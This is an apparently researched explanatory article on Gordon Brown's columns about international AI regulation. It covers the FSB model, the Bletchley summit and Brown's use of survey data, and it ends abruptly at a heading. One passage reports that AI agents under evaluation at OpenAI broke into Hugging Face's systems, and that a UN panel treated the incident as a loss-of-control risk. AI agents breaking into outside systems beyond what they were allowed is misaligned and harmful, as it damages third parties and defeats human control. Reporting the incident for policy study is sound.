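# Gordon Brown's columns on international rules for artificial intelligence

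## Who Gordon Brown is and what international AI regulation means

Gordon Brown is a Labour politician who was prime minister of the United Kingdom from June 2007 to May 2010. He writes regularly in the Guardian, on the commentary site Project Syndicate and elsewhere about how to repair cooperation between countries. He includes artificial intelligence (AI) among the problems he wants governments to handle together.

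Brown's background is in economics and finance. He ran the Treasury as chancellor of the exchequer from 1997 to 2007, longer than anyone else in modern times, and began by giving the Bank of England control of interest rates. The job also involved negotiating with other governments. In a speech as foreign secretary, *A global financial system that works for all*, Ed Miliband (2026) recalled advising Brown at the Treasury before the 2005 Gleneagles summit, which Miliband called the biggest debt relief effort for a generation.

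Since leaving office, Brown has worked mostly with multilateral institutions, bodies such as the United Nations (UN) or the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that many member states run under common rules. He has been the UN's Special Envoy for Global Education since 2012 and the World Health Organization's ambassador for global health financing since 2021. In May 2026 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, gave him an unpaid part-time post. According to the UK government's *Appointment of Gordon Brown as the Prime Minister’s Special Reviewer* (2026), he advises on global finance and cooperation, particularly international partnerships to fund defence and security. None of these posts is about AI. Brown writes about it as someone who has chaired international negotiations, most famously in London in April 2009.

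### The London summit and the Financial Stability Board

The G20 is a forum of the largest economies. Its presidency rotates each year and its agreements are not legally binding. The UK held the presidency in 2009, and Brown chaired the leaders' meeting in London on 2 April, about six months after the American bank Lehman Brothers collapsed and set off a worldwide financial crisis. The leaders pledged an additional $1.1 trillion to restore credit, growth and jobs, most of it through the IMF, which lends to countries in financial difficulty. They also promised tighter supervision of financial markets.

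Opinions of the summit were divided from the first day. Uri Dadush (2009), in *G20 Falls Short on Crisis Response, but Advances a New World Order*, judged that the leaders had fallen well short of an adequate response, though he credited them with recognising the growing weight of developing economies. Brookings' *The April 2009 London G-20 Summit in Retrospect* (2010) called the summit an enormous success, mainly citing the G20 countries' combined $5 trillion of economic stimulus as a major reason why the recession bottomed out.

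It is harder to tell how much of that sum the summit itself produced. Brookings acknowledged that governments made many of the stimulus decisions over time rather than at the meeting. Governments had also quarrelled publicly beforehand about what to count. The United States and the UK wanted to count only new spending and tax cuts, while continental European governments wanted to include "automatic stabilisers" such as unemployment benefit, on which spending rises in any recession. With both included, IMF figures put the stimulus at an average of 2.6 percent of 2007 GDP a year for 2008 to 2010, above the IMF's target of 2 percent. Brookings called the quarrel a false debate because both kinds of spending support demand. That is a fair point about the economics, but unemployment payments rise whether or not leaders meet, so the larger total is weaker evidence for what a summit can do.

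The summit also established the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, had founded a smaller Financial Stability Forum in 1999 so that financial authorities could exchange information. In 2009 governments opened it to the whole G20, Spain and the European Commission, broadened its mandate and renamed it, as the FSB (2009) announced on the day of the London summit. G20 leaders endorsed its charter at their next meeting, in Pittsburgh that September.

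Central bank governors, heads of supervisory agencies and deputy finance ministers make the FSB's decisions in a plenary. They decide by consensus, so a determined member can hold up a standard. Each member puts the agreed minimum standards into effect through its own national rules. Banks answer to their national regulator, not the FSB. Members also accept periodic peer reviews, which draw on public assessments by the IMF and the World Bank, and the FSB reports on how well they have kept their commitments.

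The FSB cannot force its members to comply. It says that it is not based on a treaty and that its policies are not legally binding. Article 23 of the *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) disclaims any intention to create legal rights or obligations. Brookings (2016) observed that if the FSB remained a network of national authorities, its members would inevitably bear much of the responsibility for carrying out its decisions. Its advantage is that the officials who agree on a standard are largely the ones with the power to impose it at home.

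### Forms that international regulation of AI could take

International regulation of AI means rules for AI that several governments agree on and apply, whether or not they are legally binding. It differs from national law, which one country makes and enforces on people and companies within its jurisdiction. It also differs from a voluntary commitment, a promise by a company or government that no law or treaty enforces.

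A 2023 review by Maas and Villalobos, which *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites, sorted the many proposals for international AI regulation into seven institutional models. Four basic forms account for most of them: a scientific panel, shared standards, inspection and a binding treaty. Each form already exists in some other field, and governments can combine them.

**A scientific panel** assesses the published research on a subject and summarises it for policymakers. The usual example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). According to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the IPCC's repeated assessments have helped governments to reach a consensus on climate change and coordinate their responses. Unlike a national law, a panel's findings are not binding, and its members promise nothing about their own conduct, as companies do when they make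 voluntary commitments. A panel's work is a preparation for regulation, because governments that disagree about how dangerous a technology is are unlikely to agree on rules for it, and a common body of evidence removes one source of disagreement.

The FSB produces **shared standards**, which governments agree on and then each turn into domestic rules. Until a country does so, nobody can enforce the standard there, so it is close to a voluntary commitment, except that many governments have accepted the same text and, in the FSB's case, submit to review by the others. AI already has a modest example in the non-binding recommendation that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the European Union later used the recommendation's definition of an AI system in the AI Act, which is binding law.

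An AI version of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) would have less to build on than the FSB did in 2009. Every large economy had a central bank and financial supervisors with legal powers long before then, but public bodies that test advanced AI models have existed only since 2023.

**Inspection** means that outsiders check whether a country or company is keeping its agreements. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, does this for nuclear material. Its inspectors visit facilities and compare what they find with what the state has declared. National regulators inspect under their own country's law, whereas IAEA inspectors enter a country because its government has consented. Inspection also produces an independent finding on whether a promise has been kept, which a purely voluntary commitment does not.

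Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" are common, and most depend on inspecting something physical, usually the specialised chips on which companies train their models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviewed several such schemes, including an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA and a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It found that all of them rely on tools that are not yet good enough, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a company followed the rules during training. Other critics doubt that the IAEA is a good model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a common complaint that the IAEA has had trouble with enforcement, and describes an alternative in which AI governance grows into a patchwork of overlapping institutions.

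**A binding treaty** creates legal obligations for the states that ratify it. The example AI researchers cite most often is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which sets out what states owe one another, with the IAEA checking compliance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts this combination among the strongest precedents for AI. A government that breaks a treaty violates international law, whereas breaking a voluntary commitment does some harm to its reputation. A treaty is still weaker than national law because it does not bind states that stay out and no world police force enforces it. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later.

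Private companies do most of the work at the frontier of AI. In *Why the world needs the UN to keep an eye on AI*, Yu Xiong (2026) thinks this makes coordination much harder than it is for nuclear materials or climate policy. A treaty binds states, so each state would normally need a domestic law to bind its companies. Xiong also warns that companies could move to whichever country has the loosest rules.

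*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists only one binding treaty among the current international instruments on AI, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights. The convention binds only the states that ratify it and needs five ratifications to enter into force. The other instruments listed are "soft law", meaning principles, recommendations and dialogues. The best known of these non-binding texts came out of a summit in England in 2023.

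### The Bletchley summit and what followed

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, convened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, on 1 and 2 November 2023. It focused on frontier AI, the most capable AI models at a given time. Just over a hundred people took part, including Kamala Harris, then vice-president of the United States, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk attended from the industry.

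Sunak also invited China, which was controversial. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, defended the decision in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He argued that a set of rules could not properly be called global unless China signed it, and that leaving China out would not slow its development of AI.

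Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, and New Zealand joined a year later. The original group included the United States, China, Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. In the text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either because people deliberately misuse them or because people fail to keep them under control. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also agreed that many of the risks are "inherently international in nature" and are best addressed through cooperation between countries.

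The practical part of the declaration is much more cautious. The signatories set out to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in their own countries, accepting that these might differ with national circumstances and laws. They encouraged companies to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities, and agreed to meet again in 2024. The declaration contains no common rule for models, no inspectorate, and no penalty for governments or companies that ignore it.

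A separate agreement covered testing. In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government reported a plan to test frontier models before and after release. Participating countries agreed, "depending on their circumstances", to develop their own capacity for evaluation and safety research. Participating companies agreed to support independent evaluation and testing of the next version of their models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had already published safety policies for the summit. The UK launched an AI Safety Institute to test models and commissioned a report on the state of the science from the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

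These commitments were voluntary. A promise to "support" testing did not oblige a company to wait for the results, and the government reported no agreed standard that a model had to pass and no power to stop its release. The testing agreement also had fewer members than the declaration. Martin described it as a deal between a western subset of the governments and the big American technology companies, and found both texts thin on detail. He still thought the summit worthwhile because it had started a discussion that nobody had held in the early years of the internet. He called it "more a conference than a summit" and thought it was never going to produce a legally binding agreement. Matthew Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, similarly judged the package limited but close to the best that anyone could have expected two weeks earlier.

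Further summits were held in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The United States and the UK declined to sign the closing statement in Paris. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, and Bengio is one of its two co-chairs. The United States voted against the panel, along with Paraguay, and called it "significant overreach", according to Xiong. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before governments gathered in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel said that policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but may miss the chance to use it if they wait until it is conclusive, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). In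 September the panel published a paper on an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people can reliably keep such agents under control, according to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), though it did not predict a severe loss of control. Like the IPCC, the panel can advise governments but cannot make rules for them. The next Global Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, during the UK's presidency of the G20.

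## What Brown wrote about AI from 2023 to 2025

Brown wrote often about international cooperation between 2023 and 2025 but said very little about AI. His clearest complaint about the lack of AI rules is half a sentence in a September 2023 speech. He mentioned AI once in each of two 2024 articles, first as a benefit that protectionism puts at risk and then as a subject on which cooperation is slowing. Three other columns from these years do not mention it.

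Searches found no column by Brown that is mainly about AI. By January 2025 he had published 117 commentaries on Project Syndicate. The latest five on his author page there, *Gordon Brown*, were about the World Health Organization's funding (twice), the reform of multilateral institutions, the treatment of women in Afghanistan, and school meals. Any account of his views on AI rules has to start from his wider argument about international institutions, which he repeated with small changes throughout the period.

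### September 2023: the G20 and missing AI rules

In *A New Multilateralism*, published in the magazine Foreign Policy on 11 September 2023, Brown (2023) complained that the Biden administration preferred bilateral and regional deals to the institutions the United States had created after the Second World War. He attributed the problem to three shifts. The United States no longer dominates a world that now has several competing centres of power. Governments that once let economics drive politics now make economic policy serve national security. And the belief that more trade makes citizens better off has given way to a belief that restrictions will protect them. Brown proposed a "new multilateralism", in which the United States would lead reformed institutions by persuading other countries instead of instructing them.

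He also argued that smaller groupings would not be enough. A free trade zone led by the United States would meet opposition from the countries left out and from a protectionist Congress. A coalition of democracies would have to exclude American allies such as Singapore and Saudi Arabia, and a pact between the great powers would anger most of the other 190 or so countries. "Clubs, large or small, will not give the world the stability it needs", he wrote. The testing agreement that some western governments and American companies reached at Bletchley less than two months later was such a club, though Brown was writing about trade and security.

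When Brown listed the disruptions that make global cooperation necessary, he named climate change, pandemics, financial instability and excessive inequality, but not AI. In its newsletter, Foreign Policy (2023) advertised his plan to refinance and revive the UN, the World Bank and the IMF.

He did bring AI up the next day, 12 September, in a lecture at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in Geneva. G20 leaders had just met in New Delhi, and Brown thought they had achieved little beyond a diplomatic success for India. He counted "no advances in the regulation of artificial intelligence" among the summit's failures, as Shahbaz Rana (2023) reported in *G20* for Pakistan's Express Tribune. The others were the lack of new climate finance and of real relief for debt and famine in Africa.

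This is the closest Brown is known to have come in these years to asking for AI rules in his own words. The complaint implies that he considered the G20 a proper place to make them. Rana did not report him saying which systems the rules should cover or who should enforce them. In the same complaint, Brown faulted the G20 for doing nothing to prevent a "splinternet", a division of the internet into separate western and Chinese systems. That concern differs from the misuse and loss of control that governments discussed at Bletchley seven weeks later.

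Brown reviewed the New Delhi summit again that month in *Fixing Global Governance*, a column for Project Syndicate, but this time he left AI out. He argued that the rulebook countries had followed since 1945 was "no longer fit for purpose". The column, about a thousand words long, was mostly about money. The Oman Observer's reprint, *Fixing global governance* (2023), has his full list of the summit's failings: scant debt relief, a gap in climate finance, and only $25 billion in extra American support for the World Bank when a report to the G20 had recommended $260 billion a year. He came closest to AI when he remarked that China and the West were putting up "iron curtains" in technology, trade, investment and data.

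Some of the evidence for Brown's wider argument is inconsistent. In Foreign Policy, he illustrated the rise of nationalism with about 55 civil wars, about 60 secessionist movements, and 70 border walls and fences as of 2019, more than four times the number in 1990. In the lecture a day later, he gave about 60 civil wars, about 50 secessionist movements, and 75 walls and fences, double the number in 1990. The two wall totals are nearly the same, so they cannot be both double and more than four times the 1990 number. Nationalism may well be rising, but these figures are a poor measure of it.

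### *Permacrisis* and AI as a source of growth

Later in September 2023 Brown published a book, *Permacrisis: A Plan to Fix a Fractured World*, with the economists Mohamed El-Erian and Michael Spence and the writer Reid Lidow. The title refers to a run of crises that come too fast for governments to recover between them. El-Erian blamed the crises on failed approaches to growth, economic management and global governance.

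The book discusses AI mainly in its argument about growth, which was not Brown's part. He and Lidow wrote about the politics, while Spence and El-Erian wrote about the economy, as Spence explained in Varsity's *‘The permacrisis need not be permanent’*. Spence, who shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics, explained his reasoning in an interview with the Washington AI Network (2023), a podcast, on 21 November. After the 2008 financial crisis, the world economy grew slowly because people and companies were not spending enough. Now, he said, growth is limited by what the economy can produce. Workforces are ageing in the countries that account for more than three-quarters of world output, companies are paying to diversify their supply chains, and productivity growth has fallen. AI could ease all of this by letting each worker produce more.

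Spence's main evidence was a customer-service experiment by Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and colleagues, who trained an AI system on recorded calls and gave it to half of the agents. Productivity rose, most of all among the least experienced. Spence conceded that one workplace is "not the whole economy". He also warned that technology and finance firms might adopt AI quickly while other sectors lagged behind, as happened in earlier rounds of digital technology. Inequality would then widen, he argued, and the economy would lose much of the gain, so he wanted governments to help small businesses catch up.

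Brown also hoped that AI would raise growth. In a Bloomberg television interview on 25 September, carried in The Peninsula's *AI can save the world from a decade of low growth* (2023), he predicted a low-growth decade without "the productivity surge that AI can give us". He expected AI to change accountancy, law, medicine and teaching for good. Verdict, a business technology site, reported that the speakers at the book's launch in London the same day collectively argued that policy was concentrating on AI's dangers at the expense of its benefits. Brown himself again warned there of a splinternet, this time as a result of refusing to cooperate with China.

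Spence made the same point about policy on the podcast. He did not object to protecting people from misuse, but thought governments should put as much effort into getting the economic benefits. He said that rules on copyright and intellectual property would be hard to write, and that regulating technology internationally is "less straightforward than domestically". These are Spence's opinions; Brown did not take part in the interview. Spence relayed only Brown's views on finance: a World Bank that pays for global public goods, and an IMF with a wider mandate that covers digital currencies. Neither Spence nor the host mentioned the Bletchley summit, held three weeks earlier, and a search found no comment on it by Brown.

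The book's reliance on growth drew criticism from the left. In *Book Review*, written for the London School of Economics, the geographer Danny Dorling (2023) argued that its remedies came from a "hypercapitalist ethos" and would entrench inequality. Spence's own worry about uneven adoption lends some support to that objection in the case of AI. A surge in productivity raises total income but doesn't determine who receives it, so a plan that relies on one also needs a way to distribute the gains.

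### An open letter and the articles of 2024

The strongest statement on AI governance that Brown signed in these years was an open letter to world leaders, written by others. The Elders, a group of former statesmen and campaigners, and the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, published it on 15 February 2024. *Elders and Future of Life Institute release open letter* (The Elders, 2024) lists Brown as a co-signatory, along with the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Mohamed ElBaradei, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

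The signatories asked governments to begin setting up worldwide oversight of AI, so that it becomes "a force for good, not a runaway risk". They described AI, along with climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons, as a threat to all humanity, but admitted that nobody yet knew how significant AI's risks would be. They wanted governments to conclude a pandemic treaty and relaunch nuclear arms control talks, but named no treaty, institution or negotiation for AI. Brown's signature shows that he accepted this wording, but it is weaker evidence of what he would do about AI than his own column would be.

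In his August 2024 Guardian column, *It's August 2024*, Brown (2024) wrote about AI only as an opportunity. He described a world with 56 conflicts, the most since the Second World War, drifting towards rival American and Chinese systems. He thought it was also close to the greatest advances in medicine, AI and environmental technology since the arrival of electricity. Those advances could bring the biggest rise in prosperity for decades, but countries risked losing it to protectionism and nativism. He wanted open trade and stronger institutions, and did not ask for rules on AI.

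A month later he treated AI as a subject for cooperation. In *We Must Place Our Hope in Multilateralism*, an article for the IMF's magazine based on a speech he gave in April, Brown (2024) cited the fund's estimate that a fragmenting trade system could cost up to 7 percent of global GDP. He listed slower "cooperation on global issues such as the green transition and AI" as a further harm. He wrote nothing else about AI in the article and proposed no regulation of it, and the cooperation could mean joint research as easily as common rules. A year earlier, in Foreign Policy, he had given the IMF's estimate as 0.2 to 7 percent, and at the lower end the economic case for urgency would be slight.

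Brown and El-Erian (2024) again did not mention AI in *Toward a Fifth World Order*, a long October column for Project Syndicate. They described how governments had underfunded the postwar institutions. At its foundation, the IMF could draw on resources equal to roughly 3 percent of global GDP to help 44 countries, but it now has 0.85 percent for 191. In the 1980s it offered Mexico a third of what the country needed to restructure its debts, which gave it enough influence to press banks into a settlement. After Zambia defaulted in 2020, the fund supplied less than a tenth of what was needed, and negotiations with creditors lasted four years. The examples Brown and El-Erian gave of "new" issues the IMF has had to take on were climate change, gender disparities and inequality.

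### The proposal for a new global charter

By April 2025 Donald Trump was back in the White House and a tariff war with China had shaken financial markets. Brown (2025) responded in the Guardian with *The ‘new world order’ of the past 35 years is being demolished*. He concluded that the post-Cold War order could not be restored and that countries would eventually have to agree on an updated global charter. It would be modelled on the UN Charter of 1945 and the Atlantic Charter of 1941, in which Roosevelt and Churchill set out their aims for the postwar world.

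He wanted countries that believe in cooperation to pledge themselves to it and to start work at once on security, climate, health, humanitarian aid and trade. He also wanted them to try to win over sceptics such as Trump by agreeing that nations should share burdens fairly. He did not mention AI in the column, either among these urgent subjects or among the crises that an interconnected world is exposed to.

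The column marks a change in how Brown expected to reach this goal. In 2023 he had dismissed clubs of countries and looked to the United States to revive institutions open to everyone. He now wanted a coalition of willing countries to begin without waiting for the United States, although he still hoped that Americans would lead again by persuasion. The two positions are compatible if the coalition stays open to newcomers. The change matters for AI because a coalition without the United States would lack authority over many of the companies that build the most capable models.

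At the end of 2025 Brown returned to the theme on Project Syndicate, arguing that multilateralism was not dead. *Gordon Brown on multilateralism* again started from three shifts, but these now included the move from a rules-based order to a power-based one. AI was more prominent by August 2026, when the Guardian listed it with human rights and climate in the summary under the headline of Brown (2026), *Around the world, people are rejecting divisive and dangerous politics*.

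### How AI fits the argument for reformed institutions

Throughout these texts, Brown argues that power has spread to many countries, so the United States can no longer settle matters with a few allies. The worst problems cross borders, so no country can solve them alone. He says the institutions founded after 1945 reflect an older distribution of power and lack the money for what governments now ask of them, so governments should reform them. He considers the G20 the right forum for agreeing on the reforms because its members produce around 80 percent of world GDP and include China, whereas the G7's share has fallen to 43 percent.

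Brown introduces AI at the second step, as another problem that crosses borders. He gives some idea of why national action fails on the older problems. A country that does nothing about its emissions still benefits from the cuts that others make, and a financial crisis in one country spreads to the rest. He describes no such mechanism for AI, but others have, which makes his premise plausible. Yu Xiong, for example, warns about companies relocating, which explains why a government might hesitate to regulate first.

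Brown's argument that international institutions are outdated is harder to apply to AI. His best evidence concerns the IMF, where countries with 13.7 percent of the world's population hold 59.1 percent of the votes, while India and China together have 9 percent. That is a strong reason to change the IMF, but no postwar institution has the job of regulating AI, so governments would have to found a new body or give an existing one more to do. Brown and El-Erian warned about adding duties without money. They feared that the World Bank's new work on climate would come at the expense of education and health unless rich countries paid more, and they thought the World Health Organization was already struggling to finance its most basic tasks.

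In the IMF article, Brown proposed reforms to international institutions but gave none of them a task concerning AI. He wanted the WTO to resolve disputes through negotiation, the IMF to give early warning of crises and restructure debts, and the World Bank to invest in people and the environment. The G20 would get a permanent secretariat and a system for representing smaller countries. A secretariat would help, because negotiations on AI could easily outlast one country's presidency. Somebody would still have to decide whether the rules cover the training of models, their uses or the chips they run on, and whether to enforce them through inspection, national law or peer pressure. The Financial Stability Board was one possible design. Brown cited the London summit in the article as proof that cooperation can work, but he did not suggest there that anyone copy the board for AI.

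Brown, who disliked protectionism, counted technology bans among the measures breaking up the world economy. But many proposals for policing AI depend on governments knowing where advanced chips go, and some would deny chips to countries that break the rules. A limit on chip sales can be a trade weapon, a safety measure or both, and Brown gave no test in his 2024 articles for telling them apart.

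In the Guardian in August 2024, Brown was more specific about why countries would agree to cooperate. He wrote that Europe depends on trade, poorer countries need money from richer ones, and middle powers such as India and Indonesia do not want to choose between Washington and Beijing. He added that China needs export markets to become a high-income country and that the United States can no longer get its way alone. These are reasons to keep markets and lending institutions working, but they apply only partly to AI, where a government may believe that its companies are ahead and would lose their lead under common rules.

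Critics doubted that the programme was realistic even on the economy. *Permacrisis* invited readers to imagine a world in which policymakers coordinate well at home and abroad, and promised that it "can be our world". Steven Kamin (2024), an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, called this impossibly ambitious in *Book Review—Permacrisis*. He thought readers would learn something about many subjects but end up "little wiser about how to fix our fractured world". He also questioned the book's diagnosis, because whether global growth is falling depends on which years one compares.

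Brown based his case partly on precedent, repeatedly citing Kennedy's nuclear test ban treaty, the arms reductions that Reagan and Gorbachev agreed, the protection of the ozone layer and the London summit of 2009. Each shows that rivals can reach an agreement when they want one. But these agreements dealt with particular problems, and Brown admitted in *Fixing Global Governance* that the G20's broader 2009 plans for coordinating growth had "fizzled out" as western countries turned to austerity. This record supports Brown's view of the smaller promises, but Kamin's view of the large one.

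Brown and El-Erian came close to conceding this in October 2024, two months after Kamin's review. They wrote that a sweeping redesign of the multilateral institutions was unlikely to happen, and that progress would have to come one initiative at a time. They applied this approach to debt, trade and climate finance. It suits AI better than a new world order does. Governments could, for instance, agree on common tests for frontier models without first redistributing votes at the IMF.

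## The Guardian column of August 2026 and its survey

Brown came closest to discussing who could regulate AI in *Around the world, people are rejecting divisive and dangerous politics*, which the Guardian published on 26 August 2026. He addressed Andy Burnham, who had just become prime minister, and argued that the public wants governments to cooperate. He wrote that the United States, China and Russia will not lead, so a group of other influential countries should, and that these countries have the votes in international bodies to make progress. He mentioned AI in a list of subjects on which people want action, and again when he asked whether such a group could ever overrule the United States and China.

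### What Focaldata asked

Brown's evidence about public opinion is a survey by the polling company Focaldata for the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity. He is a trustee of the foundation, as he told his readers. According to the foundation's *Demanding Results* (2025), Focaldata questioned 36,405 adults in 34 countries from 8 August to 10 September 2025, so the answers were almost a year old when the column appeared. The national samples ranged from 708 to 1,266 people, with margins of error of about two to four percentage points. Focaldata recruits through online panels, whose members in poorer countries are probably better educated and better connected than the general population. This may have raised the high scores in India, Kenya and Nigeria.

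The Rockefeller Foundation, Focaldata's client, had an interest in the results. It published them alongside a $50 million programme to redesign international cooperation, and its launch statement quoted Brown saying that "the data is clear". However, Focaldata did all the research itself, and its *Landmark survey reveals strong but fragile global support for cooperation* (2025) links to the full data tables. Brown's column does not use the word "fragile" from that title.

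The survey's main question was whether people agreed that their country should cooperate to solve global challenges, "even if it means compromising on some national interests". Fifty-five percent agreed strongly or somewhat. Brown wrote that only 20 percent said no. *Demanding Results* gives no worldwide figure for disagreement, but if Brown's is right, a quarter of people neither agreed nor disagreed.

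Brown called this "a most demanding question" and took the answers as a rejection of every "my country first" doctrine. He did not mention the results of two other questions Focaldata asked in the same survey. In the first, a harder question, people had to choose, and 46 percent wanted their country to pursue its own interests even if others disagreed, while 44 percent wanted it to compromise. The second asked about their general attitude to cooperation. The largest group, 37 percent, called it important but said it should not override national interests, and 28 percent thought it essential.

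He also claimed that clear majorities on every continent oppose populist nationalist leaders. *Demanding Results* reports no question about such leaders. Even on the main question, agreement was 50 percent in Latin America and 49 percent across the Middle East, North Africa and Turkey. The survey does support the more modest conclusion that in most of these countries more people accept some compromise than refuse it.

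### The figure on AI

Brown wrote that more than 70 percent of the global public want their governments to uphold human rights, fund humanitarian aid, and act on the climate crisis and on "AI and cyber security". He linked to *Demanding Results*, which contains no question about AI. Its closest item is "cybersecurity and digital governance", and 88 percent of respondents said international cooperation was very or somewhat important for dealing with it.

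Cybersecurity's score was high, but all 17 issues Focaldata asked about scored at least 80 percent, including the protection of cultural traditions. A better guide is the question that let people choose up to five issues as most important to them. Cybersecurity fell into a lower tier on that question, behind concerns such as food, jobs and health.

The 70 percent figure may come from other research. The Rockefeller Foundation ran another 34-country survey in 2026, and Brown had more polling done for his book. In the same part of the column, he linked to a Paris Peace Forum paper on AI risks, whose title describes cyber policy as a "governance blueprint". The paper is the closest the column comes to a model for AI rules, but Brown did not discuss it.

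Other polls give a mixed picture of how much people care about AI. Focaldata polled people on cooperation again shortly before the 2025 G20 summit, questioning 19,192 people in 18 countries between 31 October and 7 November (*New report reveals opinion on international co-operation*, 2025). Sixty percent accepted some national compromise. Their top priorities, according to the Rockefeller Foundation, were preventing wars, access to food and clean water, and climate change. But when the research firm Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about their main worries for the next five years, just over a third chose the development of AI. That was more than chose immigration or energy security, Zhang and Johnson reported in *AI becomes a top global concern* for GZERO Media.

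Even if the 70 percent figure for "action" on AI were reliable, it would not show what kind of action people want. Somebody could say yes because they want better protection for hospitals against hackers, government funding for safety research, a national law or a treaty. Combining AI with cyber security makes the answer even vaguer, because a person may care about only one of them. To measure support for binding international rules, a pollster would have to ask more specific questions, such as whether people would let foreign inspectors into their country's AI companies or accept a delay to a useful product because other governments had doubts about it. The drop from 55 to 44 percent when Focaldata pressed people to choose suggests that such trade-offs affect support.

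Binding rules also need an institution that people trust to apply them. Focaldata found that 58 percent trusted the UN and 60 percent the World Health Organization, but only about 44 to 50 percent trusted the IMF, the World Bank and the WTO. Reuters' *Poll shows huge support for global cooperation, but failing grades for UN* (2025) was a little harsh on the UN, though fair on the economic bodies that Brown most wants to strengthen. People were more willing to support cooperation if they saw proof that it works, and 75 percent would support it if it solved global problems effectively. Such proof would be hard to find for AI safety rules, because their main success would be accidents that did not happen.

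### The countries Brown wants to lead

Brown reported that the American, Chinese and Russian governments are more unpopular than ever and that people look elsewhere for leadership. He named Canada, Australia, Italy, Japan, the UK, France, Brazil and South Korea, in that order. He added that the people of these countries are the most eager to cooperate and to lead.

The 2025 results on cooperation contradict Brown. Of his eight countries, South Korea (73 percent), Brazil (64) and Italy (56) scored above the average of 55 on the main question, while Australia (54), Canada and the UK (52 each) and France (49) scored below it. Japan, at 34 percent, came last among the 34 countries surveyed. Americans, at 61 percent, were more willing to compromise than people in six of the eight countries, and Chinese respondents, at 68 percent, were more willing than those in seven. Russia was not in the survey.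 Brown may have had newer figures, and he did write that Americans prefer working with others to going it alone. But in these results, public opinion does not separate the countries he hopes will lead from the two he expects to resist.

### Do these countries have the votes?

Brown wrote that countries other than the United States, China, Russia and "their satellites" control 75 percent of the votes at the IMF and the World Bank. A country's share of IMF votes depends mainly on its financial contribution, which reflects the size of its economy. In April 2017 the United States had 16.53 percent and China 6.09 percent, according to the IMF's *Executive Directors and voting power* (2017), and the shares have barely changed since. Russia has about 2.6 percent. Together the three hold just over 25 percent, so Brown's figure is almost exactly right if no satellites are subtracted. He did not name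 any. The World Bank's main lending arm divides its votes in a similar way.

But the 75 percent belongs to all the other IMF members, including India, Saudi Arabia and Iran. Brown's eight countries hold roughly a quarter of the votes, about as many as the three powers they are supposed to outvote. Japan, France, the UK, Italy and Brazil together hold just under 20 percent, according to figures the IMF published in 2016. Canada, Australia and South Korea are not among the ten largest members and have at most about 2 percent each.

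A majority is enough for everyday IMF business such as approving a loan, but an amendment to the founding articles must be accepted by three-fifths of the members, holding 85 percent of the total votes, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement*. Brown's 75 percent is ten points short. Any group with more than 15 percent of the votes can block an amendment. The United States has more than that on its own, while China and Russia together have less, so Brown most needs to persuade the United States.

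The United States has used this power, or at least delayed its consent. In December 2010 the IMF's governors agreed to double its core funds and give more weight to emerging economies such as Brazil, China and Mexico, which is the kind of reform Brown wants. More than four years later the United States had still not approved the package, and key parts could not take effect without US approval (Congressional Research Service, 2015). The amendment entered into force only in January 2016, after Congress had approved it. By then members with 94 percent of the votes had accepted it.

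Brown also counted 12 of the 15 votes on the UN Security Council and two of the five vetoes. His arithmetic is correct. Five members are permanent and can each veto a resolution: the United States, China, Russia, the UK and France. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. A resolution needs nine votes and no veto, so 12 votes are enough to pass one unless the United States, China or Russia vetoes it. The British and French vetoes would not help it pass, because a veto can only block a resolution. A majority could not abolish the veto either, because amending the UN Charter requires ratification by all five permanent members.

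Brown also claimed "huge majorities" at the WTO and the World Health Organization. The WTO decides by consensus in practice, so a majority there has little effect. His better example is a new system for arbitrating trade disputes, which a group of WTO members set up after the United States had paralysed its appeals body. World Health Organization members adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025 without the United States. Both cases support Brown's view that countries can go ahead without the United States. But China takes part in the trade system and backed the pandemic agreement, so neither case shows that countries can go ahead when both the United States and China stay out.

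None of these votes gives anyone authority over AI. In February 2026, a majority in the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, outvoted the United States to appoint the members of the scientific panel on AI. But the panel can only advise, and a General Assembly majority could not make rules for American companies.

### "Unlikely"

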